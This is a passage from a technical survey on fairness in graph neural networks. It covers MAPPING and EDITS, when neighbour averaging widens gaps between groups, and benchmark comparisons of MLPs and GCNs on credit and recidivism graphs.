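$A_{kl}$ is the distance between the features of people $k$ and $l$, adjusted so that every row and column of distances averages zero. $B_{kl}$ is the corresponding adjusted distance for the sensitive attribute, and $\mathcal{V}^2$ is the distance covariance. $\mathcal{R}^2$ ranges from 0 to 1 and, in a large enough sample, approaches 0 only if the features and the attribute are independent. $\mathcal{R}^2$ also works for several attributes at once.

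To separate the effects of features and links, Song and Palanisamy generated data on 2,500 artificial people with two sensitive attributes. They made biased and unbiased versions of the features and of the links, then trained a GNN on each combination.

| Features | Links | Distance correlation between predictions and attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | 27.5% |
| Biased | Unbiased | 26.8% |
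| Unbiased | Biased | 17.0% |
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 12.6% |

Compared with the unbiased data, biased features added 14.2 points and biased links added 4.4. Deleting the two attributes from the biased features lowered the distance correlation between features and attributes only from 72.76% to 72.68%. In the classifier test, a one-layer GCN could infer the attributes of most people after learning those of a small fraction, and biased features again had a larger effect than biased links.

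### How MAPPING cleans the data

Song and Palanisamy's method, MAPPING, changes the features and links before anyone trains a model, so its output works with any GNN. It has four steps:

1. Delete the sensitive attribute and its closest proxies. A feature goes if its distance correlation with the attribute exceeds a threshold, such as 70%. It also goes if it is among the features most related to the attribute and also among those least related to the label.
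2. Give each remaining feature a weight and adjust the weights to reduce leakage while keeping the data close to the original.
3. Give each link a weight and train a one-layer GCN to predict the label, with a penalty if its predictions depend on the attribute.
4. Delete every link whose weight ends up below a threshold, and restore the others to full strength.

The second step minimises

$$\lVert \tilde{X} - \hat{X} \rVert_2 + \lambda_1 \lVert W \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{V}^2(\hat{X}, S) - \lambda_3 L_a$$

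where $\tilde{X}$ holds the features left after the first step, $\hat{X}$ the reweighted features and $W$ the weights. The first term keeps the features close to their old values, the second favours small weights, and the third penalises dependence on the attribute. $L_a$ is the error of a second model that tries to recover the attribute, so subtracting it rewards features that make this model fail. The third step minimises $L_c + \lambda_4 \mathcal{V}^2(\hat{Y}, S)$, where $L_c$ is the error in predicting the label and $\hat{Y}$ the predictions. Each $\lambda$ sets how much its term counts.

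The results below are averages over ten runs, with the plain GNN first and the same GNN on MAPPING's data second.

| Graph | GNN | AUROC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 74.3 → 70.9 | 31.4 → 4.5 | 22.6 → 4.0 |
| German | GraphSAGE | 71.1 → 69.9 | 14.0 → 3.7 | 7.1 → 2.4 |
| German | GIN | 67.2 → 71.5 | 14.1 → 2.2 | 9.8 → 2.4 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 91.1 → 93.3 | 9.3 → 2.8 | 8.2 → 0.7 |
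| Recidivism | GraphSAGE | 90.4 → 91.4 | 4.4 → 3.5 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| Recidivism | GIN | 91.1 → 90.1 | 9.9 → 2.5 | 7.8 → 1.6 |
| Credit | GCN | 73.3 → 73.3 | 9.0 → 1.4 | 6.1 → 0.2 |
| Credit | GraphSAGE | 74.2 → 74.1 | 19.5 → 4.9 | 15.9 → 2.6 |
| Credit | GIN | 73.8 → 72.0 | 9.4 → 5.1 | 7.4 → 3.9 |

The parity gap shrank in all nine cases, and AUROC never fell by more than 3.5 points. In every case, MAPPING had a smaller parity gap than three earlier methods, including Agarwal and colleagues'. On the German graph, however, its gap was less than one point below the next-best method's, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

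Another weakness of the German results is that the gaps may have shrunk partly because the GCN and GraphSAGE models approved nearly everyone. With MAPPING, both were right about 70.8% of the time, barely more than the 70% they would get by approving everyone. This objection is weaker for Recidivism, where MAPPING raised the GCN's accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% while cutting both gaps.

Song and Palanisamy also tested the method with parts removed. For the GCN on the German graph, the parity gap was 25.7 points without both feature steps and 5.9 without both link steps, compared with 4.5 for the full method. Removing the link steps made little difference, even though 80% of links join members of the same group, because links can only pass on information that the features contain. If men's and women's records look alike, averaging over mostly male neighbours gives much the same result as averaging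 over mostly female ones.

Kose and colleagues found similar evidence with a simpler method. They took a model already trained on the German graph and removed the influence of the five features most correlated with the sensitive attribute. The parity gap fell from 34.7 points to 9.5 with no loss of accuracy, whereas doing the same for five random features left the gap at 32.6.

### Do privacy and fairness improve together?

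Song and Palanisamy argue that reducing unfairness between groups can also protect privacy. In their artificial data, simple cleaning of features and links lowered the classifier's accuracy at inferring the attributes by about 10%. It also reduced the distance correlation by nearly 50% for one attribute and 40% for the other. They report that MAPPING limited the inference of gender on the German graph even when the classifier had many known cases to learn from.

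If nobody can infer the attribute from the vectors, the parity gap must be close to zero. But the attribute can still be easy to infer when the gap is small, as the example of the unused race number shows.

In Song and Palanisamy's experiment with two attributes, fairness by age improved greatly while the privacy of age hardly changed. When they applied MAPPING to gender and age together on the German graph, the GCN's parity gap for age fell from 28.6 points to 4.9. But the classifier inferred age about equally well from the original and the cleaned data, and it improved rapidly as it received more people's ages.

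MAPPING also has a privacy drawback, because whoever runs it needs the sensitive attribute to calculate the penalties. A bank that has never recorded its customers' race would have to collect or estimate it first.

Other kinds of privacy can get worse as fairness improves. Song and Palanisamy cite a 2021 study of data in ordinary tables by Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri, which found that making models fairer between groups made it easier to tell whether a person's record was in the training data. On graphs, Zhang, Yuan and Pan found in 2024 that treating similar individuals more alike made it easier to infer who was linked to whom. Neither result contradicts the MAPPING experiments, which concern only the inference of sensitive attributes.

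A fair model also can't protect data that is already public. Song and Palanisamy (2026) showed in *Taipan* that someone could infer several sensitive attributes at once from a graph whose owner had removed them. The method used knowledge gained from another graph and didn't require access to any model. Attributes are often related, so inferring one makes the others easier to infer, and links between similar people add to the risk. The inference still worked when the two graphs came from different populations, or when the owner had released the data with formal privacy protections. The study covers only homophilous graphs, so its findings may not apply to race in the Recidivism graph.

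## When averaging over neighbours widens the gap between groups

A model amplifies a difference between groups if the gap in its outcomes is larger than a stated baseline. One baseline is the gap in the true labels, which tests whether the model exaggerates a difference already in the data. Another is the gap of an MLP trained on the same features, which tests whether the links widen the gap. A model can exceed one baseline but not the other. Revealing people's groups does not by itself count as amplification, because a graph can do so without changing anyone's outcome.

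Papers on fair graph neural networks often treat amplification as an established effect of message passing. *FairProp* (2026), which proposes a fairer way to pass messages, repeats the claim in its introduction. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Most links join people of the same group.
2. Averaging over neighbours therefore makes the groups easier to tell apart.
3. The classifier uses this clearer signal, because group membership is correlated with the label.
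4. The groups' rates of positive predictions move further apart.

Counting edges settles the first step. The second follows from a short calculation, but only under assumptions that similarity graphs don't meet.

### How much averaging sharpens a group difference

Take two groups of equal size. Repayment marks average $+m$ in one group and $-m$ in the other, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each. Everyone has $d$ neighbours, and a share $h$ of them belong to the person's own group. For someone in the first group, the expected average of the neighbours' marks is

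$$hm + (1-h)(-m) = (2h-1)\,m$$

For someone in the second group it is $-(2h-1)m$. The distance between the groups therefore shrinks from $2m$ to $2(2h-1)m$, because some neighbours come from the other group. But averaging also cancels out individual variation. If the neighbours' marks are independent and $m$ is small, the average of $d$ marks has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. How easily the groups can be told apart depends on the distance between them divided by this spread:

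$$\frac{2m}{\sigma} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2(2h-1)m}{\sigma/\sqrt{d}} = (2h-1)\sqrt{d}\cdot\frac{2m}{\sigma}$$

Averaging multiplies a small group difference by $(2h-1)\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of neighbours and $h$ is the share of links that stay within the group. With 34 neighbours, the average in the Recidivism graph, this factor is 3.5 if 80% of links stay within the group, as in the German graph, but 0.23 if 52% do, as in the Recidivism graph. The next table shows how averaging changes a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in both cases, for a lender that approves everyone above the midpoint between the groups.

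| | Own mark | Average of 34 neighbours, h = 0.8 | Average of 34 neighbours, h = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between group averages | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Distance divided by spread | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Approved, higher-scoring group | 54.0% | 63.7% | 50.9% |
| Approved, lower-scoring group | 46.0% | 36.3% | 49.1% |
| Parity gap (points) | 8.0 | 27.4 | 1.9 |

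The factor exceeds 1 only if $h$ is above $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{d}}$, which is 75% for people with four neighbours and 59% for people with 34. Below that level, averaging makes the groups harder to tell apart, even if most links are between people in the same group.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, proved a more general version. Their condition covers groups of unequal size and a GCN-style average that includes the person's own record. For equal groups it comes down to

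$$\frac{1 + d(2h-1)}{\sqrt{d+1}} > 1$$

The left side is 3.6 and 0.40 in the two cases above, so including the person's own record changes little. The theorem also implies that amplification is more likely in graphs that are larger, denser or more evenly split between groups. Jiang and colleagues presented it as correcting the common belief that any tendency towards same-group links increases bias. However, the theorem concerns an upper limit on how much information about the group the vectors contain, not the gap in decisions.

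*BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reached a stronger conclusion by looking only at the spread within each group. Its theorem holds each group's centre fixed and shows that averaging shrinks people's expected squared distance from it by a factor equal to the average of 1/degree. But the theorem assumes a random graph in which every pair of people is equally likely to be linked. Links in such a graph don't depend on group membership, so the neighbours' averages would have the same centre in both groups, and the difference between the groups would mostly disappear.

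Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a two-layer MLP and a two-layer GCN on the larger Pokec sample, where nearly all friendships stay within one region. Neither model received the region as an input. They then froze each model's first layer and trained a simple classifier to predict the region from its output. Averaging over neighbours made the region easier to predict, at least on this friendship network. With the MLP's output, the classifier put everyone in the larger group. With the GCN's output, it was much more accurate for people whose neighbours mostly belonged to the smaller group.

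The same arithmetic applies to the label the model is meant to predict. *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2021) derived the factor for classes of nodes to explain why averaging helps a classifier, without reference to fairness. If most links join people with the same label, averaging also sharpens the difference between repayers and defaulters. Whether the classifier then relies on group membership depends on whether averaging strengthens the group signal or the label signal more.

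### Why similarity graphs don't fit the calculation

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ comes from assuming that neighbours vary independently, so that one neighbour's unusually high mark tends to offset another's low one. But in a similarity graph, someone with an unusually high mark has neighbours with high marks, so their average is high too.

If the neighbours' deviations from their group averages have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

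$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{d}}$$

With $h = 0.8$ and 34 neighbours, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the factor from 3.5 to 1.7. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 0.84, so averaging makes the groups harder to tell apart. Adding more neighbours doesn't raise the factor much, because the spread can never fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$.

The other half of the calculation also fails in a similarity graph, because it assumes that a neighbour from the other group has a typical mark for that group and so pulls the average towards it. A woman linked to a man has a record that resembles his, so she may not pull his average towards the women's. If there is only one feature and only near-identical people are linked, the neighbours' average is almost the same as the person's own mark, and averaging changes almost nothing.

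When a similarity graph is built from many features, averaging over neighbours preserves differences in some features and smooths away differences in others. Suppose loan size dominates the distance calculation and length of employment barely affects it. A client's neighbours then have similar loans but very different employment histories, so averaging keeps the differences in loan size and smooths away those in employment. If men take out larger loans than women, mostly the feature that separates them remains after averaging. If they differed in length of employment instead, the same graph would hide the difference. Whether averaging widens the gap therefore depends on which features determined the links, and nobody has published that in enough detail to tell for the three standard graphs.

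*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes this filtering for graphs in general. Repeated averaging quickly removes patterns that change sharply from one neighbour to the next and preserves those that change slowly across the graph. If a slowly changing pattern lines up with the sensitive attribute, it comes to dominate the vectors. The paper notes that earlier studies found graphs that increase bias and others that reduce it, and calls reconciling these effects an open problem.

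*Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also provides direct evidence that the dependence between links and features matters. Lee and colleagues randomly swapped features among nodes of the same class, which kept every link and label but broke the connection between a node's features and its neighbours'. Graph neural networks consistently predicted better afterwards, as the calculation implies, because averaging removes more noise when neighbours vary independently. They measured accuracy but not the gap between groups.

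If we ignore these problems, the calculation can still give a testable prediction. For groups of unequal size, $2h-1$ becomes the sum of the two groups' own-group shares minus 1. With the published edge counts, the factor is about 3.3 for the German graph, 4.0 for Credit and 0.24 for Recidivism. If the usual argument is right, a GCN's gap should be much larger than an MLP's on German and Credit, but no larger on Recidivism.

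### An MLP and a GCN on the three graphs

In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Xiaowei Qian and colleagues trained both models on all three graphs. The table gives their averages over five runs. The gap in the true labels comes from their group counts. In the German graph, for example, 499 of 690 people in one group (72.3%) and 201 of 310 in the other (64.8%) are good risks, a difference of 7.5 points.

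| | German | Credit | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap in the true labels | 7.5 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Parity gap, MLP | 7.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Parity gap, GCN | 36.7 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Equal opportunity gap, MLP | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Equal opportunity gap, GCN | 28.8 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy, MLP | 71.4 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| Accuracy, GCN | 71.5 | 73.6 | 84.5 |
| AUROC, MLP | 72.5 | 71.4 | 90.7 |
| AUROC, GCN | 73.8 | 67.6 | 88.8 |
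| F1, MLP | 82.3 | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| F1, GCN | 80.0 | 82.9 | 79.4 |

On the German graph, the GCN's parity gap is about five times as large as both the gap in the labels and the MLP's gap. On Credit, it is twice the gap in the labels and five times the MLP's. The GCN therefore widens the gap on both datasets relative to either baseline, with little or no improvement in AUROC, which is 1.3 points higher than the MLP's on German and 3.8 points lower on Credit.

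On the Recidivism graph, whether the GCN widens the gap depends on the baseline. Its parity gap is nearly ten times the MLP's but almost exactly matches the 7.5-point gap in the true labels, so the GCN doesn't exaggerate the difference between the racial groups. The MLP's gap of 0.8 points is the odd result. Its errors must offset the real difference, by missing more of the positives in one group, wrongly flagging more of the negatives in the other, or both. The training procedure may have contributed, since it kept the version of each model with the smallest gaps among those that predicted nearly as well as the best.

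The equal opportunity gap needs no label baseline, because a perfect model always scores zero. As the calculation predicted, the GCN does far worse than the MLP by this measure on German and Credit, and the two models are level on Recidivism. Three graphs are a weak test, particularly when they violate the calculation's assumptions, but the result suggests that racial information in the links doesn't explain the difference between the two models on Recidivism.

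The German gap is larger than the 7.5-point difference in true repayment rates, partly because a cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. Suppose a model uses only a client's group, giving everyone in one group a score of 72% and everyone in the other 65%. A lender with a cut-off of 70% would approve all of the first group and none of the second, a gap of 100 points. With a cut-off of 50%, it would approve everyone and the gap would be zero. The German links carry information about recorded gender but hardly any about repayment, so averaging over neighbours makes a real model behave more like this imaginary one.

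The same sensitivity to the cut-off makes the gap unstable. The German figure of 36.7 has a standard deviation of 11.6 between runs. In *On the Discrimination Risk of Mean Aggregation Feature Imputation in Graphs*, Subramonian, Chang and Sun (2022) found a parity gap of only about 1 point for a GCN on the German graph, smaller than their MLP's gap of about 3. They could not reproduce the unfairness that Agarwal and colleagues had measured, even with complete data. Their GCN was right 70% of the time, which is no better than approving everyone, and approving everyone would leave no gap.

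Results on Credit also vary. Lin and colleagues measured a gap of 17.9 points for a GCN. In Wang and colleagues' masking experiment, the GCN's gap was only half a point larger than the MLP's, so the links added almost nothing to it. Whether using the Credit graph's links widens the gap therefore depends on the MLP used for comparison, and Qian and colleagues' gap of 2.3 points has a standard deviation of 4.5.

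### A clear group signal that the classifier barely uses

The three similarity graphs can't show whether amplification is common in graphs with real links. Qian and colleagues also tested both models on graphs that do have real links. In the two Pokec samples, the sensitive attribute is region and the label is a person's field of work. In the graph of basketball players on Twitter, the sensitive attribute is nationality and the label is salary.

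| | Parity gap, MLP | Parity gap, GCN | AUROC, MLP | AUROC, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec, larger sample | 2.8 | 4.8 | 70.8 | 74.9 |
| Pokec, smaller sample | 6.6 | 7.8 | 72.1 | 74.9 |
| Basketball players | 4.0 | 2.0 | 72.5 | 77.0 |

In the larger Pokec sample, 95% of friendships are within a region and people have about 18 friends each, so averaging should multiply a small regional difference almost fourfold. Lin and colleagues' experiment confirms that the GCN's vectors reveal region more clearly. Yet the parity gap grew by only 2 points, plausibly because region is a weak predictor of people's work, so using it barely helps the classifier. Among the basketball players, the GCN predicted better than the MLP and had half the parity gap, although its equal opportunity gap rose from 0.8 to 3.3. So step 2 of the usual argument can hold even when steps 3 and 4 fail.

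### Links that help prediction and widen the gap

The links in existing graphs either didn't help prediction or didn't add bias, so Qian and colleagues built seven new graphs whose links were meant to do both. Two are entirely artificial, three are altered versions of the standard graphs, and two link Twitter accounts by who follows whom. The label gaps in this table are again calculated from the group counts.

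| Graph | Label gap | Parity gap, MLP → GCN | Equal opportunity gap, MLP → GCN | AUROC, MLP → GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | 1.8 → 11.0 | 4.4 → 10.4 | 87.3 → 94.6 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | 10.5 → 22.0 | 7.6 → 24.1 | 78.5 → 86.7 |
| New German | 7.5 | 7.3 → 24.5 | 3.3 → 6.2 | 72.5 → 87.2 |
| New Recidivism | 7.5 | 0.8 → 10.0 | 4.4 → 4.5 | 90.7 → 96.4 |
| New Credit | 5.6 | 2.3 → 16.9 | 1.8 → 24.3 | 71.4 → 91.5 |
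| Sport | 85.5 | 30.4 → 81.1 | 9.0 → 3.5 | 73.5 → 98.7 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 21.4 → 25.2 | 13.1 → 16.0 | 85.2 → 87.9 |

The artificial graphs each have 5,000 people. Each person gets a random group and label, then random features that correlate with both. The chance of a link between two people depends only on their groups and labels, so neighbours' features are independent given their groups and labels, as assumed in the calculation.

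In Syn-1, amplification has a cause that the usual argument leaves out. The two groups have almost the same share of positive labels, and the MLP has a small gap, but the links help some people more than others. In group 0, two people with label 0 have a 0.8% chance of being linked, while two people with label 1 have only a 0.4% chance. In group 1 the imbalance is reversed, with 0.4% for label 0 and 0.6% for label 1.

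| Syn-1 accuracy | MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, label 0 | 81.9 | 95.4 |
| Group 0, label 1 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| Group 1, label 0 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Group 1, label 1 | 76.3 | 92.3 |

The GCN is more accurate than the MLP for all four kinds of people, yet the parity gap grows from 1.8 to 11.0 points. The GCN's remaining errors are mostly positives mistaken for negatives in group 0 and negatives mistaken for positives in group 1. A lender using such a model would refuse good borrowers in one group and approve bad ones in the other.

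In Syn-2, the groups also differ in their true labels, by 11.7 points. The MLP roughly reproduces this difference and the GCN nearly doubles it. Accuracy falls slightly for one subgroup, people in group 1 with label 1, from 65.6% to 64.4%, while it rises from 73.2% to 88.5% for people in group 0 with label 1.

To make the German graph more useful, Qian and colleagues deleted 4,000 links between people in group 0 who had different labels and added 2,500 links between people who shared both group and label. They made similar changes to the Recidivism and Credit graphs. For Credit, the paper's text gives 30,000 deleted links, but its edge counts imply 300,000. The changes raised the GCN's AUROC by 13 points on German, 8 on Recidivism and 24 on Credit.

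No lender or court could build these graphs, because deciding which links to delete requires knowing who will repay or reoffend. The 4,000 deleted German links were about three-quarters of all links of their type, far more than the training cases alone would contain. The changes must therefore have used the labels of people whose outcomes the model later had to predict, so the new graphs partly encode those outcomes. The graphs are useful for studying how links affect fairness, but the accuracy figures don't show how well a model would score credit applicants.

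The results are mixed. The GCN's parity gap rose on Recidivism, from 7.4 points to 10.0, and on Credit, from 11.5 to 16.9. It fell on German, from 36.7 to 24.5, and the German equal opportunity gap fell from 28.8 to 6.2. Yet the share of same-group links hardly changed on German (80% to 79%) or Credit (96% to 95%). Once the German links carried information about repayment, the classifier probably had less reason to rely on gender. Lu and colleagues likewise caution that how strongly an edge affects message passing depends on its position in the graph as well as on whether it joins members of the same group.

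*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring* found that established methods of rearranging links to improve accuracy reinforced existing biases. The Recidivism and Credit results agree with this, but the German result shows that better links can also narrow the gap between groups.

The Twitter networks have observed links, and the GCN's parity gap does not exceed the gap in the labels in either of them. The label gap is extreme in the Sport network, where the task is to predict whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball. In one racial group 92% of the athletes have label 1, against 7% in the other, so a perfect model would have a parity gap of 85.5 points. The GCN is right 95% of the time and has a gap of 81.1 points. The MLP has a gap of only 30.4 points, but it is right just 67% of the time, and its equal opportunity gap is more than twice the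 GCN's. With the MLP as the baseline, the GCN would appear to widen the parity gap severely, when its gap is larger mainly because it predicts the labels more accurately.

In credit and criminal justice, neither the gap in the labels nor the MLP's gap is a sufficient baseline. The gap in the labels may itself result from unfair treatment, for instance if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, and a model that reproduces it would pass the test. The MLP's gap depends on how well the MLP predicts. Reporting both gaps, along with each model's equal opportunity gap and accuracy, makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

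### People whose neighbours are unlike them

Averages over a whole graph can also hide what happens to people with atypical neighbours, such as a borrower who will repay but is linked mostly to people who will default. Local homophily is the share of a person's neighbours who have the same true label as that person. In *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, Loveland and Koutra (2024) asked whether a model trained mostly on people with typical neighbours treats the others unfairly.

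They analysed a simple GNN trained on biased data, in which everyone in group 0 has label 0 and everyone in group 1 has label 1. It is then tested on two people who both have label 0 but belong to different groups. Let $h$ now stand for the share of links between people with the same label, and $h+\alpha$ for the local homophily of the two test cases. The expected difference between their scores for the correct label is

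$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{\mu_s^2}{\mu_s^2+\mu_l^2}\cdot\frac{1+d\,\big(2(h+\alpha)-1\big)}{1+d\,(2h-1)}$$

Here $k/n$ is the share of the training data in group 0, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_l$ measure how strongly the features indicate the group and the label, respectively. If the features contain no information about the group, $\mu_s$ is zero and so is the difference.

Loveland and Koutra's formula implies that the difference can shrink and then reverse as $\alpha$ falls below zero, although they interpret the result to mean that it grows as $\alpha$ moves away from zero in either direction. Suppose everyone has 10 neighbours and 80% of links join people with the same label. The last fraction is then 1 for people with typical neighbours and 1.29 at a local homophily of 90%. It falls to 0.14 at 50%, zero at 45% and −0.71 at 20%, where the negative sign means that the model favours the other group.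 People with unusual neighbours can therefore get fairer treatment than average, or face a bias in the opposite direction.

Loveland and Koutra avoided similarity graphs in their experiments, partly because most have too little variety in homophily. They used three networks of observed ties: workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, students on Facebook and users of Pokec. They compared an ordinary random split with one in which the test cases had unusual local homophily. The table shows the GNN's parity gap minus the MLP's, in points.

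| Network | Prediction | Sensitive attribute | GCN, ordinary split | GCN, unusual neighbours | GraphSAGE, ordinary split | GraphSAGE, unusual neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toloka | Banned or not | Language | −2 | 7 | −5 | −3 |
| Pokec | Occupation | Gender | −34 | −22 | −15 | 8 |
| Facebook | Major | Gender | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Across the seven models tested, unusual neighbours raised this figure by an average of 8.6 points on Toloka and 13.6 on Pokec, and lowered it by 3.4 on Facebook. The increase was largest where the test cases differed most from the training data, but three networks are too few to establish a trend.

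The negative numbers are at least as important. On an ordinary split, averaging over neighbours narrowed the parity gap on two of the three networks, where both GNNs had smaller gaps than the MLP, by as much as 34 points. Loveland and Koutra count the GCN's result on Pokec as growing unfairness, but even with unusual neighbours its gap was 22 points smaller than the MLP's, so its advantage shrank but did not disappear.

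The design of the network also affects fairness. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) compared GNNs designed for graphs in which neighbours share a label with GNNs designed for graphs in which they often don't. In artificial data, the first kind was markedly less fair in regions that one group dominated. On Pokec, the first kind had a parity gap of 6 points and an accuracy of 66%, while the second had a gap of 1 point and an accuracy of 69%.

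### Missing values filled in from neighbours

Averaging can create a difference between groups before anyone trains a model. One way to fill gaps in real records is to copy information from a person's neighbours. In their study of this practice, Subramonian and colleagues define discrimination risk as the largest difference between the groups' average values on any feature. Filling in missing values can make this measure larger than the true difference.

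In one example, six job applicants all have five years of experience, but the data record this only for the three who are able-bodied, not for the three who are disabled. Within each group, every applicant is linked to the other two, and a single link joins one disabled applicant to one able-bodied applicant. A common method called Feature Propagation fills in 5 years for the disabled applicant with the outside link and 4.33 for the other two. The groups' averages now differ by 0.45 years, and a model that screens applicants could learn to reject people because of a difference that doesn't exist.

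The error comes from how the method adjusts for the number of links. In this example, each filled-in value is proportional to the square root of a person's link count, including a link to themselves. The connected applicant has four links and the others have three, so the others get 5 × √(3/4), or 4.33. A plain average would have given all three applicants the correct value, since every known value in the network is 5.

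Plain averages can still preserve a difference that the missing data don't justify. These methods start with a guess for each missing value and update it repeatedly from the neighbours. Subramonian and colleagues proved limits on the difference between the groups after each round, and a larger value of a coefficient they call α makes the initial difference fade more slowly. For two equal groups with a share $u$ of values missing in each, and known values held fixed, their definition gives

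$$\alpha = |1 - 2u(1-h)|$$

where $h$ is again the share of a person's neighbours in the same group. If half the values are missing, α is 0.5 when links ignore group membership and 0.8 when 80% of them stay within the group. If every value is missing, α is $2h-1$ for $h$ above one half, the same factor by which one round of averaging reduced the distance between groups in the earlier calculation.

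A larger difference in a feature between groups can widen the gap in predictions, but a model may also ignore the feature. Subramonian and colleagues tested this by deleting between 10% and 90% of the values in each group and filling them in with four methods. They also tried a correction that keeps the groups' averages within a set distance of each other. On artificial graphs filled in with Feature Propagation, eliminating the difference between the averages cut a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the group from 81% to 60%, but moved the filled-in values about 21% further from the true ones. On the German and Credit graphs, the correction did not make predictions fairer, and on Credit it seemed to make the GCN less fair.

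## Correcting the graph or the messages passed along it

If averaging over neighbours can widen the gap between groups, one remedy is to change what the network averages. Researchers have tried editing the records and links, choosing each person's neighbours more evenly, rewriting the averaging rule, adding information from the other group, and giving some people more weight in training. Most of these methods aim for a small parity gap, but a model can also reach one by giving everyone the same answer, so each result needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy.

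### Editing the records and links

EDITS, which Yushun Dong and colleagues published in 2022, alternately adjusts the features and the links until the two groups' data look alike. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one group's values would have to move, on average, to match the other group's. For one feature and two groups of $n$ people, the calculation sorts each group's values and averages the differences between values of the same rank:

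$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|x^{0}_{(i)} - x^{1}_{(i)}\big|$$

In the example of six applicants, the marks are 8, 6 and 3 in group 0 and 7, 4 and 2 in group 1, so the distance between the groups is (1 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.33. After one round of averaging over the original links, it rises to 1.44. Editing the features can reduce the distance before averaging, and editing the links can reduce the distance after it.

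Zhu and colleagues tested EDITS with a two-layer GCN. On the German graph, the parity gap fell from 35.2 points to 4.1, but AUROC fell from 74.1 to 69.4. The gap fell only slightly on the other two graphs, from 12.9 to 10.9 on Credit and from 7.4 to 6.6 on Recidivism, where the equal opportunity gap rose from 5.0 to 7.5. Lin and colleagues also found modest reductions, from 17.9 to 13.3 on Credit and from 8.5 to 7.6 on Recidivism.

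EDITS is also slow on large graphs. It can add links as well as remove them, so it compares every pair of people, and the Credit graph has about 450 million pairs. Zhu and colleagues took 260 seconds to train it on Credit, compared with 23 to 92 seconds for the other methods they timed. In *FairSIN*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that EDITS ran out of memory on the Pokec networks.

FairDrop, which Indro Spinelli and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes only the links, using a method called biased edge dropout. In each round of training, it keeps a link between the groups with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$ and a link within a group with probability $\tfrac12 - \delta$. It drops half of all links at random when $\delta$ is 0, and only the same-group links, all of them, when $\delta$ is ½. NIFTY, which Agarwal and colleagues released with the three graphs, also drops links during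 training, so FairDrop's rule could replace its random choice.

On the German graph, 80.4% of links join people in the same group. Keeping equal numbers of same-group and cross-group links would require a $\delta$ of about 0.30 and leave only 31.5% of the links in each round. The numbers would be equal only across the whole graph, and Lin and colleagues point out that one person's remaining neighbours could still all come from one group.

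In Lin and colleagues' tests, FairDrop lowered the parity gap from 8.5 to 6.8 on Recidivism and from 17.9 to 14.2 on Credit. Accuracy on Credit fell from 75.8% to 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs, while accuracy on Recidivism rose from 85.9% to 91.8%. A rise that large is consistent with the suspicion that one feature in people's own records is nearly enough to predict the outcome. But Lin and colleagues ran each method with its published default settings, so other differences between the models could also have contributed.

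### When balance costs accuracy

Dropping links does no harm if they carry no information about the outcome. Suppose instead that a lender has eight new applicants, and that every same-group link joins two people who will both repay or both default. A layer again averages each applicant with their neighbours, and the lender approves scores of 5 or above. To balance the neighbourhoods, the lender drops all six same-group links, which leaves each applicant with one neighbour, from the other group.

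| Applicant | Group | Own mark | Will repay? | Neighbours | Score, all links | Score, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | yes | B, C, E | 6.25 | 7.50 |
| B | 0 | 6 | yes | A, C, F | 5.75 | 5.50 |
| C | 0 | 4 | yes | A, B, G | 5.25 | 3.50 |
| D | 0 | 3 | no | H | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| E | 1 | 7 | yes | A | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| F | 1 | 5 | no | B, G, H | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| G | 1 | 3 | no | C, F, H | 3.50 | 3.50 |
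| H | 1 | 2 | no | D, F, G | 3.25 | 2.50 |

With all ten links, the lender makes every decision correctly. C has a poor mark but good neighbours, and F has a passable mark but bad neighbours. Without the same-group links, the lender refuses C, who would have repaid, and approves F, who will default.

| Model | Correct decisions | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 8 of 8 | 50 | 0 |
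| Balanced links | 6 of 8 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Own mark only | 6 of 8 | 0 | 33.3 |

Balancing removes the parity gap but creates an equal opportunity gap, because the original parity gap came entirely from a true difference in repayment. The balanced model also makes the same eight decisions as a model that ignores the graph.

Dropping links should reduce accuracy only slightly on the German graph, where they are almost useless for predicting repayment. It could reduce accuracy more on Recidivism, where linked people tend to share the same true label. But the Recidivism links are already close to balanced by race, so this kind of correction has little to fix there.

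### Choosing neighbours person by person

Lin and colleagues' method, BeMap, balances each person's neighbourhood separately and draws a new sample of neighbours in every round of training:

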